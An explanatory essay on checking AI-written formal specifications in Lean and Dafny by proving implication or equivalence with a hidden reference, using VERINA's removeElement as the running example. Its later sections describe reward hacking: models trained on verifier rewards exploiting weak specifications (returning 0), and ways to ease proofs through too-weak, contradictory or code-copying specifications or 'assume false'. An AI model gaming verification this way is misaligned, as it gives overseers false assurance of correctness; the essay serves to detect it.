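# Comparing generated specifications with reference specifications by logical implication and equivalence

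## Formal specifications and why a model's own specification needs checking

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. A machine checks the proof. Testing runs a program on some inputs and looks at the results, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification allows. Formal verification is decades old, and its successes include the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, but it has always taken a lot of work. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) cites a figure of more than 20 person-years for seL4 alone.

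A large language model can now write a program, its specification and the proof that the program meets it, all from a request in plain English. The model can write a specification so weak that even a correct proof establishes almost nothing about the program, a problem that human verifiers mostly did not have. One way to detect this is to compare the model's specification, by logical proof, with a trusted one that the model has not seen.

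### The four artefacts

A verified program involves a description in ordinary language, a specification, code and a proof. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, gives all four for a small function, `removeElement`.

The description is of a function that takes an array of integers and an index, and returns the array without the element at that index. Elements before the index stay where they are, and elements after it move one place to the left. Indices start at 0, so removing the element at index 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5].

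The specification puts the same request into logic. It usually has two parts. The precondition is the condition that inputs must meet before the program promises anything. Here the index has to be smaller than the size of the array, since otherwise there is nothing to remove. VERINA uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and in Lean the precondition looks like this:

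```lean
def removeElement_pre (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop :=
  k < s.size
```

For an array `s` of integers and a natural number `k`, `removeElement_pre` is the proposition (`Prop`) that `k` is less than the size of `s`. If `k` is 5 and the array has five elements, the precondition is false, and the specification places no requirement on what the program does.

The postcondition is the relation that must hold between input and output whenever the precondition held. For `removeElement` it has three clauses, and the symbol ∧ ("and") joins them:

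```lean
def removeElement_post (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
  res.size = s.size - 1 ∧
  (∀ i, i < k → res[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
  (∀ i, i < res.size → i ≥ k → res[i]! = s[i + 1]!)
```

The name `res` stands for the output. In words:

- The output is one element shorter than the input.
- At every position before `k`, the output holds the same number as the input.
- At every position from `k` to the end of the output, the output holds the number that stood one place further right in the input.

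The sign ∀ means "for every" and the arrow means "if ... then". The exclamation marks let whoever writes the specification look up a position without proving that it lies inside the array. In VERINA itself, the postcondition and the code take a proof of the precondition as an extra argument, but this doesn't change what the clauses require.

Ye and colleagues show what each clause is for with examples of wrong outputs. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 2, the output [1, 2, 4] breaks only the clause about length, [2, 2, 4, 5] breaks only the clause about earlier elements, and [1, 2, 4, 4] breaks only the clause about later ones. Only one output satisfies all three clauses, because together they fix its length and every number in it.

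The code is a single line that calls a library function:

```lean
def removeElement (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Array Int :=
  s.eraseIdx! k
```

The specification doesn't mention `eraseIdx!`, and a loop that copied the surviving elements one by one would also satisfy it. A specification should constrain the result and leave the choice of method open.

Last comes the proof, which belongs to a theorem that ties the code to the specification:

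```lean
theorem removeElement_spec (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) :
    removeElement_pre s k → removeElement_post s k (removeElement s k) := by
  sorry
```

The theorem states that for every array `s` and every index `k` that meet the precondition, the output of `removeElement` meets the postcondition. The proof should follow the word `by`, but Ye and colleagues omit it from their illustration to save space and print `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. When they grade a model's proof, they count it as a failure if it still contains `sorry`.

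### How Lean and Dafny check a proof

In Lean a proof is an explicit object. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a statement is a type and its proof is a term of that type, much as a particular number is a term of the type of real numbers. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the stated type. Users rarely write such terms by hand. Instead they write tactics, which are commands that transform the goal step by step until nothing remains to prove, and Lean assembles the term from them. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished term, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger the soundness of the system, as Lean's developers explain in the reference manual. However, somebody still has to find the whole argument.

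Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, demands much less writing. The programmer puts the precondition after the word `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`. In Dafny, `removeElement` could look like this:

```dafny
method RemoveElement(s: seq<int>, k: nat) returns (res: seq<int>)
  requires k < |s|
  ensures |res| == |s| - 1
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> res[i] == s[i]
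  ensures forall i :: k <= i < |res| ==> res[i] == s[i + 1]
{
  res := s[..k] + s[k + 1..];
}
```

This text contains no proof. Dafny works backwards from the postcondition through the code to find the weakest precondition, the loosest condition on the inputs that guarantees the code will establish the postcondition. It then forms a formula that *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) writes as P ⟹ wp(s, Q), meaning that the stated precondition P implies the weakest precondition of the program s for the postcondition Q. (Here s is the program, not the array.) The formula goes to an SMT solver, a program that decides many logical formulas automatically. If the solver can show that the formula is always true, Dafny accepts the program. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a division of labour in which the solver handles the low-level reasoning and the user handles the high-level structure of the proof.

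For a function this simple, the solver should need no help. On harder ones, it may miss a proof that exists or run out of time. Dafny's developers also warn that a program can verify once and then fail after a small change, even a change of platform. Programmers can help the solver by adding hints, such as intermediate assertions or loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop). A rejection in Dafny may therefore mean that the code violates the specification or that the solver failed to prove that correct code meets it.

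### What an accepted proof leaves open

In either tool, an accepted proof certifies that the code meets its formal specification. The check does not use the English description. Lean's developers explain in their chapter on validating proofs that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. Dafny's developers likewise tell beginners that Dafny proves that the code matches its annotations "(assuming they are correct, of course!)".

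The parenthesis carries a lot of weight. Suppose that someone specifies `removeElement` with the right precondition but keeps only the clause about length:

```lean
def removeElement_weak (s : Array Int) (k : Nat)
    (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
  res.size = s.size - 1

def dropLast (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Array Int :=
  s.pop

theorem dropLast_meets_weak (s : Array Int) (k : Nat)
    (h : removeElement_pre s k) :
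    removeElement_weak s k (dropLast s k) := by
  simp [removeElement_weak, dropLast]
```

The library function `pop` removes the last element of an array, so the program `dropLast` ignores `k`. Given [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 2, it returns [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps the 3 it should have removed and loses the 5. VERINA's full postcondition rejects this output because its third clause requires a 4 at position 2. The weak postcondition accepts it, and the one-line proof is valid, with no placeholders or illegitimate assumptions. The weak postcondition would also accept a program that returned an array of zeros of the right length.

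The flaw in a specification like this is easy to overlook because nothing in the specification is false. The correct program also produces an array one element shorter than its input, so checking correct code against the weak specification reveals no problem. The flaw appears only when one asks which wrong programs also satisfy the specification. Dafny's developers demonstrate the same problem to beginners with an absolute-value method. They specify only that the result is not negative, then replace the method's body with one that always returns 0. Dafny accepts the new body, and excluding it requires further postconditions that relate the result to the input.

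The weak specification is also easier to prove. For `dropLast`, the proof only needs the fact about how `pop` changes the length of an array, while a proof of the full postcondition has to account for where every element ends up. A model that forgets a clause therefore has an easier proof to write, and if its training rewards it whenever the verifier accepts, it is also rewarded for the weaker specification.

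This problem occurs in practice. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs, using the verifier's verdict as the reward. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but closer inspection showed that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its attempts after feedback, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the two runs differ in more than the filtering, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploiting weak specifications. Thakur and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier Lean dataset with automatically generated specifications, some of them loose enough that a program could pass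 by always returning zero.

In Tan's experiment, the tasks came with weak specifications, and the models only had to find the holes. A model that writes its own specification can create such holes, even without any intention to cheat. A wrong program can also satisfy a precise specification. For example, a model could write `dropLast` and then give as its postcondition that the output equals `s.pop`. This fixes the output completely and makes the proof trivial, but the program is still wrong. To guard against this circularity, even when a model has produced both the code and a specification, Ye and colleagues require a proof that the code meets their own specification.

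That protects the verdict on the code, but it leaves open whether the model's specification was any good. Comparing its text with the reference specification can't settle this, because a correct specification may look quite different from the expected one. For example, a model could specify `removeElement` by requiring the output to be the first `k` elements of the input followed by everything after position `k`. This has almost no symbols in common with VERINA's three clauses but means the same thing. Textual comparison works when a person supplies the statement, and Lean's developers recommend it for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in advance, and a tool called `comparator` checks that the submission proves exactly that statement, down to the definitions it uses. When the model writes the specification itself,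 we have to compare meanings, which in a proof assistant requires another theorem.

To check a model's specification, evaluators hide a trusted reference specification from the model while it writes its own, the generated specification. They then require a proof that the two are equivalent, or at least that every program meeting the generated specification also meets the reference.

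## When one specification is at least as strong as another

A specification divides all possible programs into those that meet it and those that don't, so comparing two specifications means comparing two sets of programs. Let P(x) be the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) the postcondition that relates x to an output y. For now, think of a program as a function f that turns every input into some output. The specification (P, Q) admits f if, for every input x,

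P(x) → Q(x, f(x)).

Lean can express the definition directly, with α for the type of inputs and β for the type of outputs:

```lean
def Admits {α β : Type} (P : α → Prop) (Q : α → β → Prop)
    (f : α → β) : Prop :=
  ∀ x, P x → Q x (f x)
```

For `removeElement`, x consists of the array `s` and the index `k`, and y is the output `res`. The program set of VERINA's specification contains every program that removes the right element when `k` is in range, whatever it does otherwise. The weak specification that fixes only the length has a larger program set, which also contains `dropLast`.

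One specification is at least as strong as another if the set of programs that satisfy it is a subset of the other's. Stronger specifications are harder to meet, so their sets are smaller. Two specifications are equivalent if their sets are the same. A postcondition that is always true is the weakest specification, since every program satisfies it. An unsatisfiable specification counts as at least as strong as any reference, because its set is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set.

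### Two implications that are enough

Program sets are usually infinite, and it is easier to compare the two preconditions and then the two postconditions. Write (P, Q) for the reference and (P', Q') for the generated specification. The generated specification is at least as strong as the reference if both of these hold for every input x and output y:

- P(x) → P'(x)
- P(x) ∧ Q'(x, y) → Q(x, y)

To see why, take any program f that meets the generated specification, and any input x that satisfies P. Since P implies P', the input also satisfies P'. The program meets (P', Q'), so its output satisfies Q'(x, f(x)). Now P(x) and Q'(x, f(x)) both hold, and together they imply Q(x, f(x)). The argument works for every x that satisfies P, so f meets the reference. In Lean the whole proof takes one line:

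```lean
theorem at_least_as_strong {α β : Type}
    {P P' : α → Prop} {Q Q' : α → β → Prop}
    (hpre : ∀ x, P x → P' x)
    (hpost : ∀ x y, P x ∧ Q' x y → Q x y)
    (f : α → β) (hf : Admits P' Q' f) : Admits P Q f :=
  fun x hx => hpost x (f x) ⟨hx, hf x (hpre x hx)⟩
```

A stronger specification has a postcondition that accepts fewer outputs and a precondition that excludes fewer inputs. Weakening the precondition strengthens the specification because a program need not do anything useful on excluded inputs. If the precondition excludes fewer inputs, the program must satisfy the postcondition on more of them, so fewer programs meet the specification.

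Object-oriented programming has the same pair of rules. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) defines when objects of one type can replace objects of another without causing unexpected behavior in the code that uses them. Each method's precondition in the original type must imply its precondition in the replacement, so that every call that was legal stays legal. The replacement's postcondition must imply the original's, so that whatever the calling code could rely on remains true. In the paper's example, a stack can replace a bag, a collection from which one can remove some unspecified element, because removing the element that arrived last is one of the things a bag may do. 32-bit integers can't replace 64-bit integers, because some calls that succeed on the larger type would fail on the smaller.

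The reference precondition P also guards the comparison of postconditions, limiting it to inputs on which the reference requires something. Without this guard, the implication can fail because of inputs that the preconditions exclude. Suppose a model gives `removeElement` the right precondition and the reworded postcondition mentioned earlier, in which the result is the first `k` elements followed by everything after position `k`. This postcondition agrees with VERINA's on valid indices. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 5, though, the first five elements are the whole array and nothing comes after them, so the model's postcondition accepts the unchanged array, while VERINA's requires an array of four elements. The plain implication Q' → Q therefore fails, even though both preconditions exclude this input.

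### The reverse direction and VERINA's names

Two implications in the opposite direction establish whether the generated specification is also no stronger than the reference. Ye and colleagues have a name for each of the four. They call a generated specification sound if its program set is small enough to contain only correct programs, and complete if the set is large enough to contain all of them. "Correct" here means that the program meets the reference. They then apply the two words separately to the precondition and the postcondition:

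| Implication | VERINA's name | What a counterexample shows |
|---|---|---|
| P → P' | P' is sound | The generated precondition excludes an input that the program has to handle |
| P' → P | P' is complete | The generated precondition allows an input that the reference excludes |
| P ∧ Q' → Q | Q' is sound | The generated postcondition accepts a wrong output for a valid input |
| P ∧ Q → Q' | Q' is complete | The generated postcondition rejects a right output for a valid input |

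Ye and colleagues illustrate the precondition tests with two off-by-one errors in `removeElement`. In both cases the array is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], whose valid indices are 0 to 4.

Suppose the generated precondition is "`k` is less than the size minus 1". For an array of size 5 and `k` = 4, the reference precondition is true, since 4 < 5, but the generated one is false, since 4 < 4 is false. So P → P' fails, and the generated precondition is unsound. A program could return an empty array when asked to remove the last element and still meet the generated specification, as long as it removed elements correctly at all other indices.

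Now suppose that the generated precondition is "`k` is less than the size plus 1". At index 5 it is true, since 5 < 6, but the reference precondition is false. So P' → P fails, and the generated precondition is incomplete. The specification now covers more inputs than necessary, and the postcondition, if unchanged, becomes impossible to satisfy. At index 5, VERINA's clauses require a four-element output that agrees with the input at positions 0 to 4. Position 4 lies outside a four-element array, so Lean's lookup returns a default value, which is 0 for integers, but the input has a 5 there. No output qualifies, so the set of programs that meet this specification is empty and excludes even the correct program. The specification is therefore at least as strong as the reference, but useless.

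To test whether a postcondition is complete, we can exchange the roles of the two specifications in the derivation above. This gives P' ∧ Q → Q', with the generated precondition as the guard, whereas VERINA uses P in both directions. The choice matters when P' is narrower than P. Take the precondition "`k` is less than the size minus 1" again, and add to the correct postcondition a clause that `k` is less than the size of the output. The extra clause is true for every input that this precondition allows, so every correct program meets the generated specification. VERINA's test still fails, because at index 4 the output has four elements and the extra clause is false. If both precondition tests succeed, P and P' hold for the same inputs, so the two guards give the same result. The choice of guard therefore doesn't affect whether a specification passes all four tests, but it can change which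 component is identified as faulty when a specification fails.

### Older versions of the same comparison

This logic dates back to at least 1969, when Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gave two rules of consequence. If a program guarantees some result, it also guarantees everything that the result implies. If it works under some precondition, it also works under any condition that implies that precondition. Together, the rules show that a program that meets (P', Q') also meets (P, Q) whenever P → P' and Q' → Q, which is the condition above without the guard.

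The guard appears in the refinement calculus, a method for turning a specification into a program in small steps, each justified by a law. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) treats specifications as programs that a computer may not yet be able to run. One program refines another if it satisfies every specification that the other satisfies. One law lets a developer weaken the precondition. Another, in its simplest form, lets the developer strengthen the postcondition, provided that the old precondition and the new postcondition together imply the old postcondition. Strengthening Q to Q' first and then weakening P to P' requires exactly the two implications derived above.

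Morgan and colleagues also had to deal with specifications that no program can meet, which they call miracles and which refine everything. To keep the laws simple, they decided not to test for miracles at every step. They could leave the test out because a developer who strengthens a specification too far will never manage to turn it into executable code. The same safeguard works when a language model has to supply a program and prove that it meets the specification, since the proof shows that at least one such program exists, but it is missing when the model submits only a specification.

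The closest precedent for today's benchmarks is Zaremski and Wing's 1997 paper, *Specification Matching of Software Components*. They wanted programmers to be able to search a software library by what its functions do. Types alone are a poor guide, since 31 of the 47 functions in the C mathematics library take one floating-point number and return another. Instead, the programmer writes a specification as a query, and a theorem prover compares it with the specifications in the library. The query corresponds to the reference (P, Q), and the library function's specification corresponds to (P', Q').

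Zaremski and Wing define several kinds of match, from strict to relaxed. Three of them line up with choices that benchmark designers now face:

| Match | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pre/post | P ↔ P' | Q ↔ Q' |
| Plug-in | P → P' | Q' → Q |
| Guarded plug-in | P → P' | P' ∧ Q' → Q |

They also define versions that ignore the preconditions altogether, for programmers who are willing to check the inputs themselves before each call.

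An exact match is often too strict a requirement, as one of their queries shows. It describes a function that adds an element to a container, requires the container to hold fewer than 50 elements, and guarantees only that the container grows by one. A stack's `push` has no such limit and also specifies the resulting container. It is therefore a plug-in match but not an exact one, and the programmer can use it safely. Training schemes for language models can also use this looser criterion. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) reward a Dafny specification that is at least as strong as the reference, without requiring equivalence.

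Guarded plug-in match uses P', the library function's own precondition, as its guard, whereas VERINA uses P. Zaremski and Wing chose P' because the library function's postcondition may only make sense where that function's precondition holds. For their `pop` function, they can't prove that the stack shrinks by one unless they assume that it wasn't empty. But guarding with P' rejects some specifications that are at least as strong as the query. Suppose that a model specifies `removeElement` for every index, with no precondition, and requires the result to be the first `k` elements followed by everything after position `k`. An out-of-range index then leaves the array unchanged. Every program that meets this specification also meets VERINA's, and P ∧ Q' → Q holds. But P' is always true, so P' ∧ Q' → Q must also hold at index 5, where it fails. P is the better guard for deciding whether a generated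 specification is strong enough, because the reference doesn't constrain what happens on inputs outside its precondition.

Zaremski and Wing also had difficulty finding the proofs. They proved 11 matches from which all their other examples followed. Their prover proved four without help, but needed advice on strategy for three and extra lemmas for the other four. A match may exist even when the prover finds no proof, so they suggested also trying to prove the negation, which would show that there is no match.

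### Preconditions inside postconditions

The two implications are enough to establish that a specification is at least as strong as another, but they aren't always necessary. The mismatch arises because there are two ways to write a condition on the inputs. An author can make it a precondition, or can leave the precondition empty and put the condition inside the postcondition, as the "if" part of an "if ... then". Here is `removeElement` in the second style:

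```lean
def removeElement_pre_any (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop :=
  True

def removeElement_post_guarded (s : Array Int) (k : Nat)
    (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
  k < s.size → removeElement_post s k res
```

Write A(x) for "the index is in range" and R(x, y) for VERINA's three clauses. Suppose that this version, with precondition "true" and postcondition A(x) → R(x, y), is the reference, and that a model generates the ordinary version, with precondition A and postcondition R. A program f meets the reference if, for every x,

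true → (A(x) → R(x, f(x))).

Removing the redundant "true" leaves A(x) → R(x, f(x)), the condition for meeting the generated specification. Exactly the same programs therefore satisfy both specifications.

The component-wise test still rejects the generated specification. The implication P → P' becomes true → A(x), which is false for any out-of-range index, so the test counts the precondition as unsound. The implication P ∧ Q → Q' also fails, because for the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 5, the reference postcondition accepts any output, including [7], while the generated postcondition rejects [7].

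If the roles are reversed, so that the reference has the precondition and the model writes the "if", only P' → P fails. A scheme that requires only a specification at least as strong as the reference would accept the model's answer. The verdict on two specifications that admit the same programs thus depends on which one is the reference.

One remedy is to join each precondition to its postcondition before comparing. Zaremski and Wing call this predicate matching. To show that the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference, one proves, for every x and y,

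(P'(x) → Q'(x, y)) → (P(x) → Q(x, y)).

The generated specification implies the reference exactly when every program that meets the generated specification also meets the reference, provided that at least one program meets the generated specification. Suppose the implication fails for some input x and output y. Then we can take a program that meets the generated specification and change its output on x to y. The changed program still meets the generated specification but violates the reference. Requiring the implication in both directions gives what Zaremski and Wing call exact predicate match, which they note is less strict than exact pre/post match.

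The joined form also shows when the component-wise test is too strict. The joined form is equivalent to two requirements. The first is P ∧ Q' → Q, as before. The second is that Q accepts every possible output for any input that P allows and P' excludes. The "if" version of `removeElement` accepts every output when the index is out of range, but VERINA's own reference accepts exactly one output at index 4, so the precondition "`k` is less than the size minus 1" really is too narrow. If a reference rules out at least one output for every input that its precondition allows, and some program meets the generated specification, then the two implications are necessary as well as sufficient. Benchmark authors can get close to this by putting conditions on inputs in the precondition and not in the postcondition.

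The stricter test has some merit, however, because the two versions admit the same programs only if every program returns some output on every input. Hoare's notation describes a program's results if it finishes, but doesn't require it to finish. In Morgan and colleagues' calculus, a program must finish whenever the precondition holds. With the precondition "true", it must return something even for an index out of range, but with the precondition A it may run forever on such an index. The difference also matters in Dafny, where the calling code must establish the precondition before the call, but has nothing to establish if the precondition is empty.

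Whether these differences should count against a model depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. For simple functions that always return, the differences mostly reflect style, and it makes more sense to compare the full sets of programs that satisfy each specification, as CLEVER does with a theorem that quantifies over implementations.

### Two meanings of "complete"

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs, and they use "sound" and "complete" in almost the opposite way from VERINA. They compare a specification with the program itself on input-output pairs. They call a specification sound if it accepts every pair the program produces, and complete if it accepts no other pairs.

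Huang and colleagues give the example of a method that returns the largest element of an array, with a postcondition that requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. For the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], this postcondition accepts the correct answer, 5, but also 100. They call such a specification sound but incomplete. Under VERINA's definitions, the same postcondition is complete but unsound when compared with a reference that requires the actual maximum.

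| Defect | VERINA | SpecRL |
|---|---|---|
| The specification accepts wrong outputs | Unsound | Incomplete |
| The specification rejects right outputs | Incomplete | Unsound |

Preconditions follow the same pattern. Huang and colleagues treat a specification as an implication from precondition to postcondition, as in predicate matching, so it accepts any output for an input that its precondition excludes. A precondition that is too narrow therefore makes a specification incomplete in SpecRL and unsound in VERINA.

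The correspondence is close but not exact, because comparing a specification with a program can give a different result from comparing it with a reference specification. For example, suppose a function returns the position of a given number in an array. If the number occurs twice, a sensible reference accepts either position, and a generated specification that does the same is sound and complete in VERINA's sense. But if a program always returns the earlier position, the same specification is incomplete in SpecRL's sense with respect to that program, because it accepts an output that the program never produces. The disagreement is more serious when the program is faulty. A specification that describes `dropLast` exactly is sound and complete with respect to `dropLast`, but would still fail against VERINA's reference for `removeElement`.

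## Which weak specifications the comparison rejects

A model that must prove its own program correct can make the proof easier by choosing a convenient specification. The specification might guarantee nothing, guarantee only a few easy properties, exclude the difficult inputs, contradict itself, or copy the program into the postcondition. An evaluator comparing it with the reference can require equivalence or use the one-way rule, which requires only that the generated specification be at least as strong as the reference. Proving P → P' and P ∧ Q' → Q establishes this.

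| What the model writes | One-way rule | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| A postcondition that is always true | Rejects | Rejects |
| A few true but partial properties | Rejects | Rejects |
| A precondition that excludes valid inputs | Rejects | Rejects |
| A contradictory postcondition, without a program | Accepts | Rejects |
| A contradictory postcondition, with a program that must provably meet it | Rejects | Rejects |
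| A restatement of correct code, if the reference allows one output per input | Accepts | Accepts |
| A restatement of correct code, if the reference allows several outputs | Accepts | Rejects |
| A restatement of wrong code | Rejects | Rejects |

The table's results hold when the reference specification is correct, some program can meet it, and it forbids at least one output for every valid input. "Accepts" means that a valid proof exists, whether or not a prover would find it, and "rejects" means that none exists.

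### Postconditions that ask for too little

Suppose the model gives `removeElement` the right precondition and the postcondition `True`. Then P ∧ Q' → Q reduces to P → Q, which holds only if every output is correct for every valid input. The output [7] is wrong for the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 2, so the implication fails and both rules reject the specification. The reverse implication, P ∧ Q → Q', holds trivially, so an evaluator who checked only that direction would miss the weak postcondition.

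Leaving out the postcondition has the same effect, and it can happen without any intent to cheat. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. This happened because the example method in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition, and the expected results appear in checks that run later. For these samples, Dafny still verified properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right.

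Vempaty and colleagues propose a quick check of the program text that requires at least one postcondition to mention a predicate or function from a separate specification file. This catches missing postconditions but not weak ones. In their example, a method should return the largest number in a list, but the predicate `MaxCorrect` accepts any non-negative result. A method that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore passes both Dafny and the text check. A logical comparison would reject `MaxCorrect`, with that input and output as the counterexample.

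Both rules also reject a specification that lists only some of the true properties. Any subset of the reference postcondition's clauses follows from the full postcondition, so P ∧ Q → Q' always holds. The other direction holds only if the chosen clauses imply the missing ones. They don't for `removeElement`, where the length clause alone accepts `dropLast`, and adding the clause about earlier elements still accepts [1, 2, 4, 4].

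A voting problem shows how little a list of true properties may require. Dougherty and Mehta (2025), in *Proving the Coding Interview*, introduced FVAPPS, a benchmark of 4,715 programming puzzles, each with Lean theorems that a solution has to satisfy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the theorems. In sample 23, a candidate wants the vote of everyone in a group. Each voter has a price, but also a threshold: once that many other people support the candidate, the voter joins for free. The program must find the lowest total cost of winning everybody. FVAPPS attaches four theorems:

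- The cost is at least 0.
- The cost is at most the sum of all the prices.
- If every threshold is 0, the cost is 0.
- For a single voter with threshold 0 and price 5, the cost is 0.

Thakur and colleagues present a program that ignores its input and returns 0, together with proofs that it satisfies all four properties. The function returns a natural number, so the lower bound holds for any program. The upper bound holds because 0 is never larger than a sum of natural numbers. The single voter is an instance of the case where every threshold is 0. None of the properties requires the cost to be enough to win the election.

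If two voters each need one other supporter and their prices are 5 and 8, the correct answer is 5, because the candidate can buy the cheaper vote and the other voter follows. But 0 also satisfies all four properties. If a model submitted those properties as its specification, and the reference required the true minimum, this input with output 0 would disprove P ∧ Q' → Q.

Writing the real function and proving the theorems about it is much harder. Dougherty and Mehta gave a person ten hours for sample 23. The person spent the time writing the function, which required proofs that two recursive helpers terminate, and didn't finish any of the four theorems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a real function, but failed to prove the upper bound in 100 rounds of attempts. For the program that returns 0, the same upper bound can be proved with one library fact.

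For a subset of 1,083 samples, Dougherty and Mehta required a solution that passed unit tests, and they used property-based testing to look for counterexamples to the theorems. These checks filter out false theorems but can't filter out weak ones, because a correct solution satisfies those too.

### Preconditions that exclude the hard inputs

Tan gives `requires a.Length == 0` as an example of a precondition that a model could add to make a Dafny task easier. `removeElement` already requires the index to be smaller than the size of the array, so adding this precondition rules out every input. Every program then meets the specification vacuously, even if the model keeps all three clauses of VERINA's postcondition.

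If the generated precondition allows only empty arrays, the implication P → P' fails, because the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] with index 2 satisfies the reference precondition but not the generated one. An evaluator who compared only postconditions would accept this specification, because its postcondition matches the reference. The comparison also rejects a specification that moves the restriction into the postcondition ("if the array is empty, the three clauses hold"). That postcondition allows the output [7] for the five-element array and the reference postcondition does not, so P ∧ Q' → Q fails.

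Overly narrow preconditions have been rare so far. When Ye and colleagues tested ten models on VERINA, their evaluator found a precondition too narrow in at most 2.3% of any model's attempts, and too permissive in up to 11.8%. But these models only had to write a specification, so they gained nothing by narrowing the precondition, and the prompt asked for one "as permissive as possible". A model rewarded for each verified program has a stronger incentive to narrow it.

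### Postconditions that contradict themselves

A specification can also ask for too much. Suppose the model requires an output that is as long as the input and also one element shorter:

```lean
def removeElement_post_absurd (s : Array Int) (k : Nat)
    (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
  res.size = s.size ∧ res.size = s.size - 1

theorem absurd_implies_reference (s : Array Int) (k : Nat)
    (res : Array Int) :
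    removeElement_pre s k ∧ removeElement_post_absurd s k res →
      removeElement_post s k res := by
  intro h
  simp only [removeElement_pre, removeElement_post_absurd] at h
  exfalso
  omega
```

The precondition guarantees that the array isn't empty, so the two equations can't both hold. The tactic `exfalso` changes the goal to `False`, and `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, proves it from the contradictory facts about sizes. The proof never uses the reference postcondition, so it would work for any other. The precondition is unchanged, so P → P' also holds, and the one-way rule accepts a specification that no program can meet.

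The equivalence check rejects a contradictory postcondition. For the usual array and index 2, the reference accepts [1, 2, 4, 5] but the contradictory postcondition does not, so P ∧ Q → Q' fails.

As in the refinement calculus, specifications that no program can meet are ruled out if the model must also supply a program and prove that it meets the generated specification. A generated precondition P' that no input satisfies would make this proof trivial, but the comparison rejects it because P → P' fails.

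The program has to meet the *generated* specification, because a proof that it meets the reference shows only that the reference is satisfiable. The proof also must not rely on unproved assumptions. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier take a condition for granted, and after `assume false` any postcondition verifies, even a contradictory one. Tan's reward function therefore gave no reward to programs that contained this statement.

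### Specifications that restate the code

A model can take its program c and write the postcondition "the output equals c(x)". The proof that the program meets this specification is trivial. With an unchanged precondition, the one-way rule asks for

P(x) ∧ y = c(x) → Q(x, y).

Substituting c(x) for y gives P(x) → Q(x, c(x)), which states that the program meets the reference. A postcondition that restates the program therefore passes the one-way rule exactly when the program is correct. Copying `dropLast` into the postcondition fails because `dropLast` returns the wrong array. Copying also saves the model no work, since the comparison still requires the full correctness proof.

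Equivalence also requires

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → y = c(x).

The reference for `removeElement` accepts no output except the program's own, because its three clauses determine the result completely. The postcondition "the output equals `s.eraseIdx! k`" is therefore equivalent to the reference, even though it just repeats the code.

Some tasks have more than one correct answer, such as finding the position of a number that occurs twice. For the number 7 in [4, 7, 7], the reference accepts positions 1 and 2. If the model's program returns the earliest position, the restated specification accepts only 1. The one-way rule accepts this specification because the program is correct, but equivalence rejects it as too strong.

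Both verdicts are defensible. The extra strength does no harm to someone who only wants a correct program, but it is a flaw in a statement of the task, because the restatement rules out other correct programs and may lead callers to rely on getting the earliest position. Even a restatement that is equivalent to the reference gives a human reader little independent help in checking the code, and the comparison doesn't detect this because it measures only what a specification means.

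Whether models copy code seems to depend on the setting. Ye and colleagues gave models the correct code while they wrote specifications, and found no copying when they inspected the results. Incorrect code can still influence a specification without being copied. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that received a faulty implementation alongside the requirement. Of the resulting specifications that failed to expose the fault, more than half followed the faulty code instead of the requirement (81.82% for GPT-5.5), and the rest were merely too weak. Comparison with a correct reference would reject a specification that followed the faulty code wherever it accepts a wrong output.

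### What training did with weak specifications

Tan's Dafny experiment took its tasks and specifications from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of more than 12,000 tasks in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each prompt contained a description, a specification and a method with an empty body, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, had to fill in. The model earned a reward of 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Changing a precondition or postcondition also earned 0, which ruled out every evasion in the table, so the model could only exploit specifications that were already weak.

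The average of this reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Because the reward gives partial credit, an average of 58.1% means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. One of these tasks, Cowbell Packing, had a postcondition that required only a non-negative result, and the model's entire solution was `result := 0`. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts both as specification hacking, although the farm program returns the right area.

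Tan found these examples by inspecting the five validation tasks whose outputs the training run logged. Five tasks are too few to show how common the exploits were.

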